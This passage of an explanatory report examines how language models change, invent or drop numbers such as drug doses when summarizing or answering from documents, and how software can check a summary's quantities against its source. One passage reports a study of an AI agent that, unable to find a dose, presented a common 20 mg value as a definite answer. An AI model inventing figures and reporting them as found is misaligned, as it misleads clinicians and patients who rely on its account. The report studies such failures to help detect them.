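Even a successful search usually returns several passages, so the model's input may contain a starting dose, a maximum dose, a dose for patients with healthy kidneys and a dose from an old edition. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a model often repeats an outdated fact even when the correction is in the same input. Labelling the correction more clearly only partly solves this, because the model accepted an update that named the question it applied to almost as readily when the new value was false. Irrelevant numbers can also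 lower accuracy. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which adding them to mathematics problems reduced some models' performance by up to 65%. The effect on copying a dose is probably smaller, because copying requires less reasoning.

The last step is generation, where the model can have the right passage and still write a different number.

### What models do when a document contradicts them

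*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this last step, building on earlier experiments with documents that contradicted what models had learned. It compared each model's prior, the answer it gives from training alone, with its answer after receiving a document. The test had 1,294 questions on six subjects, including 249 whose answers were drug doses in milligrams from UpToDate, a reference website for clinicians. The researchers gave the models both the original documents and altered versions. For doses, they multiplied the correct figure by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10.

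The paper defines two kinds of bias:

- Prior bias is the probability that the model answers wrongly when the document is right and the prior is wrong.
- Context bias is the probability that the model answers wrongly when the document is wrong and the prior is right.

| Model | Which was right | Gave the document's answer | Gave its prior | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Only the document | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
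| GPT-4o | Only the prior | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus | Only the document | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus | Only the prior | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 | Only the document | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3 | Only the prior | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

When the document was right and GPT-4o's prior (its answer without the document) was wrong, the model gave a third answer slightly more often than it gave its prior. Priors therefore explain only some of the changed numbers. In one example, an altered document gave 1987 as the year a politician became chairman of a committee in the US Congress. The true year was 1976. GPT-4o answered 1975 without the document and 1977 with it.

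The paper reports lower bias rates than its definitions imply. By its definition, GPT-4o's prior bias should be 9.7%, because the answers that matched its prior (4.1%) and those that matched neither source (5.6%) were all wrong. The paper reports 2.1%, about half of 4.1%, and a context bias of 30.4%, half of 60.8%. The rates for all six models are halved in this way, so they seem to be percentages of the cases in both situations combined.

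Summaries also need a different standard. Wu and colleagues count it as a success when a model ignores a false document and gives the right answer, but a summary that did this would misreport its source. Judged by fidelity to the document, GPT-4o failed in 9.7% of cases where only the document was right and in 39.2% of cases where only the model's prior answer was right. Neither rate applies to ordinary documents, because the researchers planted most of the conflicts between the documents and the model's prior answers.

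One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation or aggression in adults. The figure on the original page was 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it was given no document.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg (a tenth of the original) | 20 mg |
| 12 mg (0.4 times) | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg (1.5 times) | 45 mg |
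| 300 mg (10 times) | 20 mg |

GPT-4o replaced 300 mg with a figure that was in neither the altered page nor the original, although ignoring 300 mg looks sensible. A reader would see an ordinary dose and no sign that the document gave a different one. GPT-4o did repeat the altered dose of 45 mg, which is harder to notice than 300 mg.

Across the test, models used an altered value less often the further it was from their prior. For each 10-point rise in the probability they had assigned to their prior, their use of the document also fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

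### Doses compared with years

Appendix tables in the same paper show how accurate the models were when the document was correct. Doses were much harder than years.

| Model | Doses, no document | Doses, correct document | Years, correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 86.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 82.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 53.4% | 77.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.6% | 75.1% | 98.0% |
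| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21.3% | 73.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 | 31.7% | 59.8% | 97.5% |

With the right page in its input, GPT-4o still gave a wrong dose for about 34 of the 249 questions. This may be because a page about a drug lists doses for several conditions, ages and forms, and the model has to pick one. Overconfidence is a less likely reason. GPT-4o assigned its own dose answers an average probability of 82%, and only 58% of them were right. But it was even more confident about people's names (85%), and it still got 99% of those right when given a correct document. Some of the dose errors may also be faults in the questions, because GPT-4o both wrote and screened them.

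Adding four more passages lowered accuracy on doses to 81.9% for GPT-4o and 71.9% for Claude Opus. But across all subjects, when GPT-4o's prior answer was right and the document was wrong, the extra passages reduced how often it repeated the document's answer from 58.2% to 38.3% of cases.

### Do newer models follow the document?

In simple tests, models from 2026 nearly always follow the source, even when it is wrong. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a sentence that misstated a fact, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. If the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The wording of the task had a larger effect. All five models followed the sentence almost every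 time when the prompt restricted them to the document, but only 6% to 71% of the time when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge.

This result is encouraging because summary prompts usually restrict the model to the document, but the false answers in the test were ordinary. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) found that models became less accurate when a passage contradicted what they had learned, even on tasks where the passage should determine the answer. On these tasks, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contained an implausible contradiction than when there was no conflict. This fits the olanzapine example, in which the model copied a plausible error and replaced implausible ones.

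How an error enters a document may also affect whether a model reproduces it. Jeripity Venkata compares a 2021 experiment, in which models ignored altered passages about 47% of the time, with one from 2024, in which they followed them about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers swapped a single name, so the rest of the passage still fit the old one, while the 2024 passages were fluent throughout. A typing error in a dose resembles the swapped name because it changes one figure and leaves the surrounding details unchanged.

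*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reran ClashEval's questions, but on small Llama and Qwen models. One method it tested gives a document more weight the further the document is from the model's prior, although a large difference doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The method scored well on original documents (78.9) but worse than an unmodified model on altered ones (−67.0 against −55.0).

Jeripity Venkata's facts were mainly about creative works, so it remains unclear how often a current leading model would change a dose.

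### Following, correcting or flagging the source

If a document wrongly gives 300 mg as the maximum dose of olanzapine, a model advising a patient should not repeat the figure. But as with the misprinted paracetamol dose, a model summarizing the document should not change the figure without saying so. The corrected figure might be safe advice, but the summary would misreport the source.

Correcting the figure seems safer, but it can do more harm than good when most documents are right. Take 1,000 dose questions, and suppose that 1% of the documents contain a wrong dose. GPT-4o's prior was right for 57.8% of doses and wrong for 42.2%. Using the rates at which it fell back on its prior:

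- In the 990 correct documents, 990 × 0.422 × 0.041 ≈ 17 correct doses become wrong.
- In the 10 incorrect documents, 10 × 0.578 × 0.327 ≈ 2 wrong doses become right.

On these assumptions, the model would do more good than harm only if more than about 8% of documents were wrong. This estimate is rough because the rates of 4.1% and 32.7% are averages over all six subjects. It also treats every error as equally serious, though preventing one tenfold overdose could matter more than several small changes. Training may improve the balance, since Zhang et al. (2026), in *HealthContradict*, found that fine-tuned biomedical models used correct documents well and resisted incorrect ones.

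Models that follow every document will also follow bad ones. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment in the trial reports with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the evidence were genuine. Even with a prompt that encouraged skepticism, they chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the evidence they are given, but they found no level of implausibility at which the models stopped doing so.

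The remaining option is to keep the figure and flag it, as suggested for the paracetamol misprint, but models often don't mention the suspect information in their answers. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time when the sentence contained fabricated clinical evidence and 49% of the time when it only asserted the answer. In a subset of 1,153 questions, the model's visible response left out the fabricated evidence in 52% of cases and the assertion in 87%.

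A bare assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the false option by 71 points when it seemed to come from an authority, but by only 4 points when it came from a patient. A misprint in a hospital record appears authoritative, so a model may be especially likely to accept it without comment. Developers therefore can't assume a model will flag a suspect figure without specific instructions or a separate check.

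### How numbers become tokens

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two ways of splitting numbers. Qwen and early Llama models use a separate token for each digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. If the tokenizer cuts from the left, "1250" becomes "125" and "0", and "12500" becomes "125" and "00", so only the last token differs even though one number is ten times the other.

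Most of the evidence that splitting numbers into tokens causes errors comes from arithmetic. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* links it to the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9, where the tokens after the decimal point are "11" and "9". *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined addition errors in which models misaligned the digits. For GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the rate of these errors rose and fell in a three-digit cycle as the numbers got longer, which matches three-digit tokens. But models with single-digit tokens made more of these errors overall, so changing the tokenizer may not be a simple fix.

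Copying numbers is much easier for language models than adding them. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 2,700 answers to problems with large numbers and found nine copying errors, all from small models. GPT-4o made none. Tokenization is therefore a weak explanation for why a model would change a two-digit dose in a short document.

### Long lists and verbatim text

Models copy numbers unreliably when the list is long. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had 11 open-weight models write programs that contained 100, 300 or 500 long decimals exactly as given. The models did this perfectly in 909 of 2,200 attempts with 100 numbers and in none of the 4,400 attempts with 300 or 500.

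Occasional independent slips cannot explain so sharp a drop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied every 100-number list without a mistake, about 20,000 numbers in all. That record is compatible with an error rate of at most about 0.015%. By the same calculation as for error-free notes, the chance of copying 300 numbers perfectly would then be at least:

0.99985^300 ≈ 0.96

About 96% of the longer lists should have been perfect, but none was. Haque and colleagues suggest that models lose their place. A conventional program uses a counter to track which item comes next, but a model has to work this out again from the text at every step, and long rows of digits look alike. A wrong digit is also hard to recover from, because the rest of the number doesn't reveal the mistake.

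Some models may also have stopped early, possibly because of a limit on output length. No attempt at 500 numbers included more than 271. The scoring treated missing and altered numbers alike, so the experiment doesn't show how often digits changed. A list of 15 drugs is a far easier task, but a table with weeks of laboratory results could cause similar problems.

Models sometimes edit text even when told to copy it word for word. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) told small models to copy a doctor's note verbatim into one field of a form. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-4 copied it almost exactly, apart from spacing. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 consistently summarized the note instead, and once returned only an ellipsis. A very small Gemma model also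 drastically shortened it. The researchers used only five invented notes and did not count changed numbers, but a shortened note can omit a dose even though the field is labeled as the original text.

### Familiar values and missing ones

When a model fails at a task, its wrong answers may cluster on particular numbers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), small models counted ten repeated items. A Llama model with one billion parameters answered 8 every time. A larger Llama model answered 14 when spaces separated the items and answered correctly when commas did. Something similar might have happened in the stroke reports, where small models sometimes had to count attempts to remove a clot, but the stroke study did not investigate why the counts were wrong.

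A model can also fill in a common value when the source lacks the number. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an AI agent that had to find a patient's dose in a physician's order and give a definite answer, but the order did not contain the dose. The agent wrote in its log that it could not determine whether the answer was 15 mg or 20 mg, then ran code that returned 20 mg as the commonly used adult dose. The invented metformin dose described earlier was also a common one.

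Inside a language model, components called attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads mainly promote answers from the document, and others promote memorized ones. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports earlier findings that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the document and the model's memory changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to make a model copy numbers reliably.

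### Losing the words around a number

Summarizing is also harder than copying because a model can delete phrases such as "up to", "if needed" and "for the first week" and still produce a grammatical sentence.

A model can also attach a number to the wrong time when it combines sentences. Suppose a note reads: "Potassium was 5.9 on admission. We stopped ramipril, and by Friday it was 4.6." A summary might read "potassium 5.9 after stopping ramipril". Ramipril, a blood pressure drug, can raise potassium, so the reader would wrongly conclude that stopping it had not helped.

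There is little direct evidence for this explanation. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022) found that the encoders of summarization models, the parts that process the input, often represented quantities poorly. In some experiments, their representations did no better than random ones. Current models are very different, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A better test would be to have one model summarize the same documents at several lengths and then count the qualifiers lost at each length, but none of the studies here did this. Training on doctors' incomplete summaries, as in the stroke study, may also contribute.

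### Fine-tuning on financial text

Training can teach a model to insert numbers whether or not the source contains them. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, on different mixtures of financial material. Each version summarized the same 240 texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute figures, so any amount of money in their summaries was invented.

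| Training material | Examples | Summaries with a fabricated amount of money |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 5.4% |
| Financial writing | about 1,000 | 82.5% |
| Financial writing | 3,500 | 64.6% |
| Financial writing, questions and answers, and calculations | about 3,500 | 90.8% |

The fine-tuned models repeated stock phrases and amounts. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries by the model trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing. The model that was also trained on calculations wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. In one source text, a company's data center revenue had grown by 142%. The model trained on 1,000 examples gave revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 13% in its summary, and neither figure was in the text.

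Poor arithmetic does not explain these errors. In Li and Liu's tests, the original model got none of 50 financial calculations right, while a version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the answer in 32% of them. Yet the original model fabricated the fewest amounts. Li and Liu conclude that a model's ability to calculate is separate from its tendency to leave out numbers that the source does not support.

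The comparison between the two larger training sets is less certain than it looks because the model trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. This left less room for fabricated amounts, so its 64.6% is probably too low.

The automatic detector also wrongly flagged amounts that the original model had copied correctly from annual reports, so that model's true fabrication rate was close to zero, according to Li and Liu. The same error could have inflated the fine-tuned models' rates on texts that contained figures, but it is unlikely to explain their rates on texts without figures. On those texts, 96.7% of summaries by the model trained on 1,000 examples and 90.0% of summaries by the model with calculations contained a fabricated amount. The paper's abstract gives the overall rate for the model with calculations as 98%, but its tables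 give 90.8%.

These results come from one small model, which may have learned from its training examples that a financial summary always includes revenue and cash flow. Li and Liu suggest that models trained on clinical notes could similarly insert standard vital signs or laboratory values, but they did not test this. The results do not show that all fine-tuning makes models invent numbers. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on cleaned texts led to fewer unsupported medication statements than fine-tuning on the unedited ones.

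## How does a program compare a summary's numbers with the source?

A program can extract the quantities from a summary and its source, convert them to common units, pair those that describe the same thing, and compare the values. The comparison is simple, and most mistakes come earlier, because the program has to work out from prose what each number refers to. Two published methods, HERMAN from 2020 and the Quantity Hallucination Index from September 2026, carry out parts of this procedure, but their comparisons with human judgment used only news articles.

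### The steps in order

Suppose a hospital record reads, "Started digoxin 125 micrograms once daily. Potassium was 3.1 mmol/L on Monday and 4.2 on Thursday," and a model's summary reads, "Takes digoxin 0.125 mg daily. Potassium was 3.1 mmol/L on Thursday." A full check of the summary against the record has six steps.

1. Find the quantities in both texts. The record has one dose and two potassium results, and the summary has one of each.
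2. Parse each quantity into its value, unit and other parts. The "4.2" has no unit of its own, so the program takes mmol/L from the result before it.
3. Normalize the quantities. The program converts 0.125 mg to 125 micrograms and treats "once daily" and "daily" as the same frequency.
4. Pair each quantity in the summary with the one in the record that describes the same thing. Thursday's potassium in the summary goes with Thursday's potassium in the record.
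5. Compare the values under a stated tolerance. The doses agree, but 3.1 and 4.2 do not.
6. Report the mismatches, the summary quantities that have no partner, and the source quantities that the summary left out. Here Thursday's potassium is wrong and Monday's is missing.

A program that only searched the record for the same digits would reject the correct dose, because "0.125" is not in the record, and accept the wrong potassium result, because "3.1" is.

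### Finding and parsing quantities

The simplest extractors use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "digits followed by mg". Quantulum3, an open-source library, combines such patterns with a dictionary of units. Microsoft's Recognizers-Text has separate pattern-based models for ages, currencies, temperatures and a few other types, and the user has to choose among them. Grobid-quantities uses trained statistical models and handles only scientific units. CQE, the extractor described earlier, analyzes the grammar of each sentence with 61 rules, so it can also look for what a number describes.

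Almasian and colleagues compared CQE with four alternatives on their 590 news sentences. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed and wrong extractions.

| Extractor | Value | Value and unit |
|---|---|---|
| CQE | 92.0 | 85.6 |
| Quantulum3 | 73.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| Recognizers-Text | 69.1 | 34.2 |
| Illinois Quantifier | 57.3 | 37.1 |

The test favors CQE because CQE's developers wrote the labels and treated words such as "people" in "200 people" as units, which some of the other tools don't try to detect. Even so, CQE identified exactly what a number referred to only 57% of the time, or 76% if partial overlaps count.

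The program has to extract quantities from both the source and the summary, and an error in either can spoil the comparison. CQE found 85.5% of the value and unit pairs. If its errors in the two texts were independent, it would extract the same quantity correctly from both only 73% of the time (0.855 × 0.855). The rate should be higher when a summary repeats the source's wording, because CQE will usually extract the same phrase correctly in both texts or in neither. It could be lower for clinical text, because clinicians abbreviate heavily and often leave out units.

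Some extractors are designed for such text, including *eds.quantities*, which the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP) developed for French medical documents. It recognizes "Poids : 65" as a weight even without a unit, handles ranges, and applies the unit in "1,2 et 2.4mm" to both numbers. Its developers warn that they have not rigorously validated it.

The tool also lets users write rules that infer a missing unit from the size of the number. In the documentation's example, "surface: 1.8" is taken as square metres and "surface: 50" as square centimetres. This is convenient for collecting data but risky in a checker, because under that rule a wound of 1.8 cm² recorded without its unit would become 1.8 m², roughly an adult's total skin area.

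Punctuation can cause errors as large as those caused by the notations ISMP warns about. AP-HP's documentation includes a weight of "40000,0 g", where the comma is the French decimal mark. An English parser that treats commas as thousands separators would delete the comma and get 400,000 g.

A program also has to ignore numbers that are not quantities. CQE filters out the 500 in "S&P 500", and the labelling rules in *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) exclude page numbers and citations. A clinical checker would need similar rules for "vitamin B12" and "type 2 diabetes".

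### Converting to common units

UCUM, the Unified Code for Units of Measure, is a set of unit codes for exchanging measurements between computers. It gives each unit a precise code, because older standards were ambiguous. In one, "cd" could mean candela or a hundredth of a day.

UCUM defines every unit by a numerical factor and the powers of its base units. A milligram is 10⁻³ grams and a microgram is 10⁻⁶ grams, so a program can convert digoxin doses of 0.125 mg and 125 µg to 0.000125 g and find that they are equal. Units can be converted to each other only if their powers match. The unit mg/dL is a mass divided by a length cubed, and 1 mg/dL equals 10 g/m³. A program can therefore convert mg/dL to g/L, which has the same powers, but will reject a conversion to grams.

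CQE's dictionary draws partly on UCUM, but the extractor only standardizes unit names. It turns "cm" into "centimetre" but does not convert centimetres to metres, so a checker built on it needs another program for conversions. The National Library of Medicine's *The UCUM-LHC Library Overview* describes free software that converts units and checks whether a compound unit such as mg/kg/h is valid.

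Conversions between mass and moles, such as mg/dL to mmol/L, also depend on the substance. The documentation for *ucum-lhc*, the code behind that library, lists the substance's molecular weight as an input. The program must therefore identify what a number refers to before converting it, so steps 3 and 4 overlap in practice.

Hospitals also have their own conventions for writing units. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, which describes a project at German university hospitals, gives the example of "G/L". It means 10⁹ per litre, but a program could easily misread it as grams per litre. The paper recommends that each hospital translate its own units, because doing so requires familiarity with the local laboratory.

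A program cannot convert a value that has no unit, whichever standard it uses. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* cites earlier findings that missing or inconsistent units affect up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems. When a unit is missing, a checker can assume the usual one or report that it could not compare the values. Reporting the problem creates more work for the reader, but assuming a unit could hide unit drift, one of the errors the check is supposed to find.

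### Pairing and comparing

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) breaks both the summary and the patient's record into statements that each have an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. A program can then find statements with the same entity, attribute and time before it compares their values. If it looked for the closest number first, it would match a potassium of 3.1 on Thursday in the summary with a 3.1 on Monday in the record and miss the error.

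The same test can have several names, such as "potassium", "serum K" and "K+". *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes PROVE, a system for checking clinical trial reports. A language model matches the labels in a report's tables to the terms the checker expects, and ordinary code then checks the numbers and denominators. This protects the result from the model's arithmetic mistakes, but if the model matches LDL cholesterol to total cholesterol, the code will compare the wrong numbers.

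The tolerance should depend on the quantity. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) checked generated patient descriptions against the original data and counted two numbers as matching if they differed by less than 0.5. That difference is negligible for a heart rate, but the same rule applied to doses in milligrams would accept a summary that changed a digoxin dose from 0.125 mg to 0.5 mg, four times the original amount.

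A percentage tolerance avoids this problem but can still be too lenient near a diagnostic threshold, as in the earlier glucose example. Solatorio's rule that doses must match exactly is safer, if the program converts units first. For a converted laboratory value, the program could allow only the difference caused by rounding the last digit.

The final report should cover both whether the summary's numbers match the source and whether the source's numbers appear in the summary. Checking only the numbers in the summary favors systems that include few of them. In Zhou and colleagues' test on Chinese financial texts, TextRank, the method that copies whole sentences, got the highest faithfulness score because it made fewer claims, so the researchers also measured how many of the claims in a human-written summary each system covered.

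When the program checks for source numbers missing from the summary, it should flag only those that must appear, such as the dose of every current drug. Someone with clinical knowledge has to write the list of required numbers.

### A paracetamol dose cut in half

The halved paracetamol dose in Fox and colleagues' census of AI scribes shows why a program has to combine the parts of a dose before comparing them. The clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day and described this as the full dose. Scribe B's note read "500mg up to four times daily".

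Both numbers in the note, 500 mg and four, are in the transcript and refer to the right drug, so even a program that paired numbers by drug name would accept them. A program can find the error by calculating how much the patient may take.

| | Consultation | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of one tablet | 500 mg | not stated |
| Tablets per dose | up to 2 | not stated |
| Largest single dose | 2 × 500 = 1,000 mg | 500 mg |
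| Doses per day | 4 | up to 4 |
| Daily maximum | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 mg | 4 × 500 = 2,000 mg |

A program could also detect that the "two" is missing from the note, but that check alone wouldn't distinguish the missing word from the many details a summary may leave out. The calculation shows that the omission halved the dose.

The program should compare the largest single dose, the shortest interval and the daily total separately, because a summary can match the source on one and not the others. If the source allows at most 1,000 mg per dose and 4,000 mg per day, a summary that allows 2,000 mg twice a day has the correct daily total but doubles each dose.

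Drug researchers have long had to calculate daily doses from free text. *Use of text-mining methods to improve efficiency* describes a rule-based program that does this for British prescriptions. During development, reviewers looked at 15,593 different instructions. The program produced an answer for 84% of them, and 5.8% of those answers were wrong.

The reviewers also objected to reading "every 4 hours" as six times a day, since few patients wake up for every dose and the program would overestimate how much they take. The developers changed the rules to distinguish an interval from a daily frequency. A checker, however, needs the maximum that the instruction permits, which is six doses a day when there is no separate daily limit.

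*Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* (Haaker, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on prescriptions from an American hospital system. The two best were GPT-4o and RxSig, a rule-based program that one of the researchers had developed earlier. GPT-4o extracted 7,051 daily doses correctly and 179 incorrectly, while RxSig got 6,845 right and 71 wrong. RxSig makes fewer mistakes partly because it gives no answer when its rules can't account for a number in the instruction. That is useful in a checker, since a person can review the unanswered cases.

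One of GPT-4o's errors was much like the scribe's. The instruction was to take half a tablet "(50 mg)" once a day. The 50 mg was already the amount in half a tablet, but GPT-4o halved it again and gave a daily dose of 25 mg. A checker that made the same mistake would flag a correct summary that gave 50 mg and accept an incorrect one that gave 25 mg. This is a reason not to use the same model to write a summary and to extract the doses used to check it, although a newer model might not make this particular mistake.

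### HERMAN: choosing among candidate summaries

*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) presents HERMAN, a system that uses a trained neural network to judge whether the article supports a summary's quantities, instead of extracting, converting and comparing them by rule. When a summarization model generates several candidate summaries, HERMAN ranks the one with the best-supported quantities first.

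To train the network, Zhao and colleagues used BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by journalists. They labelled each original summary as verified, then made an unverified copy by replacing its quantities with others of the same type from the article, so a date could only replace a date. Because every false number came from the article, the network could not identify the altered copies just by looking for numbers missing from the article. It distinguished original from altered summaries about 80% of the time.

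However, many of the examples labeled "verified" contained numbers that the article did not state, at least not in the same form. About 55% of the summaries contained a quantity, but in the test set fewer than 16% had quantities that also appeared in the article, because the journalists often put a key fact only in the opening sentence.

Zhao and colleagues tested HERMAN on three summarization models, including BART, a leading model of the time. On one standard measure of word overlap with the journalists' summaries, re-ranking raised BART's score only from 44.57 to 44.79 out of 100. Always choosing the shortest candidate raised it to 45.40. The shortest candidates contained 0.69 quantities on average, compared with 0.92 for HERMAN's choices, so a word-overlap score can improve when a system leaves numbers out.

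In a small test, three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in 7. If they had no preference, a result at least as favourable to HERMAN would still occur about 18% of the time. For 21 of the 37 pairs, at least two volunteers considered the two summaries equally unfaithful. HERMAN can only choose among the candidates it receives, so it cannot produce a correct summary when all of them are wrong.

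Two of the published examples show errors the network missed. For an article about the death of a three-year-old girl, HERMAN selected a summary that gave her age as six. Another article reported that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. HERMAN selected a summary that said the tax would rise "by 9.5%" over one that said "by 9%", and all three volunteers agreed with that choice. The article contains the figure 9.5, but the tax rose *to* 9.5%, an increase of 3.5 percentage points.

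### The Quantity Hallucination Index

The Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI) is the numerical part of CHI, the score for errors in summaries by Katwe and colleagues. It is closer to the six-step procedure. A program extracts quantities from the source, the generated summary and a reference summary, which is a human-written summary that serves as a model answer. It accepts two quantities as the same if they match in any of four ways:

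- **Exact:** the values are equal once the format is the same, as with "2,500" and "2.5K".
- **Epsilon:** the values are within 5% of each other.
- **Derived:** one value follows from others by arithmetic, such as addition.
- **Temporal:** two expressions refer to the same date, as with "last Tuesday" and the date itself.

The 5% tolerance suits "about 2.5 million" for 2,487,000, but it would also accept 104 mg for a dose of 100 mg. It is especially loose for years, since 5% of 2026 is 101 years. The index has a separate mode for dates, but a quantity only has to pass one of the four modes, so a year that the program extracted as an ordinary number could match almost any other year in the document. Derived matches have a similar weakness, because simple addition would support the false total of 21 patients in the earlier example about nausea and vomiting.

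The index then combines five factors. *I* is the set of quantities in the source (the input), *R* is the set in the reference, and *G* is the set in the generated summary. The bars mean "the number of quantities in", and ∩ means "in both".

- Extractiveness: QEF = 3|I∩R∩G| ÷ (|I| + |R| + |G|)
- Positive hallucination: QPH = 2|R∩G| ÷ (|R| + |G|)
- Over-focus: QOF = 2|I∩G| ÷ (|I| + |G|)
- Negative hallucination: QNH = the share of the summary's quantities that are in neither the source nor the reference
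- Lost focus: QLF = (|R| − |I∩R| + |I∩R∩G|) ÷ (|R| + |G|)

The first two factors raise the score and the other three lower it:

QHI = (e^QEF + e^QPH) ÷ (e^QEF + e^QPH + e^QOF + e^QNH + e^QLF)

A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful summary. If all three texts contain exactly the same numbers, QEF, QPH and QOF are 1, QNH is 0 and QLF is 0.5. The score is then:

(2.718 + 2.718) ÷ (2.718 + 2.718 + 2.718 + 1 + 1.649) ≈ 0.503

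The same calculation for other cases gives these scores:

| Case | QHI |
|---|---|
| All three texts contain the same numbers | 0.503 |
| The summary and the reference share numbers that are not in the source | 0.505 |
| The source and reference contain the same two numbers, and the summary gets one of them wrong | 0.419 |
| Every number in the summary is fabricated, and the reference's numbers are all in the source | 0.298 |

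This formula gives a slightly higher score to a summary that repeats unsupported numbers from the reference than to one whose numbers are all faithful to the source, which is a serious fault in a metric of faithfulness.

The scores in the paper's examples also don't fit the formula. In one example, the summary's only number is correct and the reported QHI is 0.95. But each factor is at most 1, so each exponential is at most 2.718. The highest score the formula can give is therefore 5.437 ÷ (5.437 + 3), or about 0.64, so either the published formula or the reported score must be wrong.

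Two of the factors, over-focus and lost focus, seem to cause much of the trouble. Over-focus is meant to penalize numbers the summary took from the source but the reference left out. As written, it counts every number the summary shares with the source, so copying a number correctly also increases a penalty. The paper's formula for relations between people and things subtracts the items the reference also contains, but its formula for quantities does not. Lost focus is meant to penalize missing numbers, but it is 0.5 when nothing is missing and 0 in the last row of the table, where every number in the reference is missing.

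Katwe and colleagues compared the index with human ratings of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Across the 16 systems, the index had a correlation of 0.39 with the average of the ratings for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. This was not statistically significant, because with so few systems the correlation would have to be about 0.5. The correlation with consistency alone, the rating closest to faithfulness, was 0.07.

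For individual summaries, the index's correlation with the consistency ratings was only 0.080, so it is almost no help in judging whether a particular summary is reliable. One reason is that 81.6% of the summaries had the highest possible consistency rating, which left little variation to predict. But MiniCheck, a model trained to check whether a source supports a sentence, had a correlation of 0.38 on the same summaries.

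The systems that wrote these summaries include BART, T5 and Pegasus, which are several years old and much weaker than current models. A further test on news, medical, legal and financial texts also used BART and a small version of T5, along with copied sentences, human summaries and deliberately corrupted ones. The results therefore don't show how the index would perform on summaries by a current model. The index also needs a reference summary, which a clinic will not have for a new patient's note.

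### What a comparison of numbers cannot detect

Some quantities are never written as numbers. Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that their index cannot verify a figure when the source only says that something "doubled". If a record says that a patient's creatinine was 90 and then doubled, a summary that gives 180 is correct, but a program that looks for 180 in the record will flag it. A summary that describes the creatinine as stable is more dangerous, because it contains no number for the program to extract and the false statement passes.

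Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, compared clinicians' notes with the tables in the same hospital records and found that the notes often give an interpretation or a trend where the tables have only measurements. To check a phrase such as "low blood pressure", a program needs a definition of "low" and the readings from the right period. Language models can interpret many such phrases, but they also make mistakes when used as judges.

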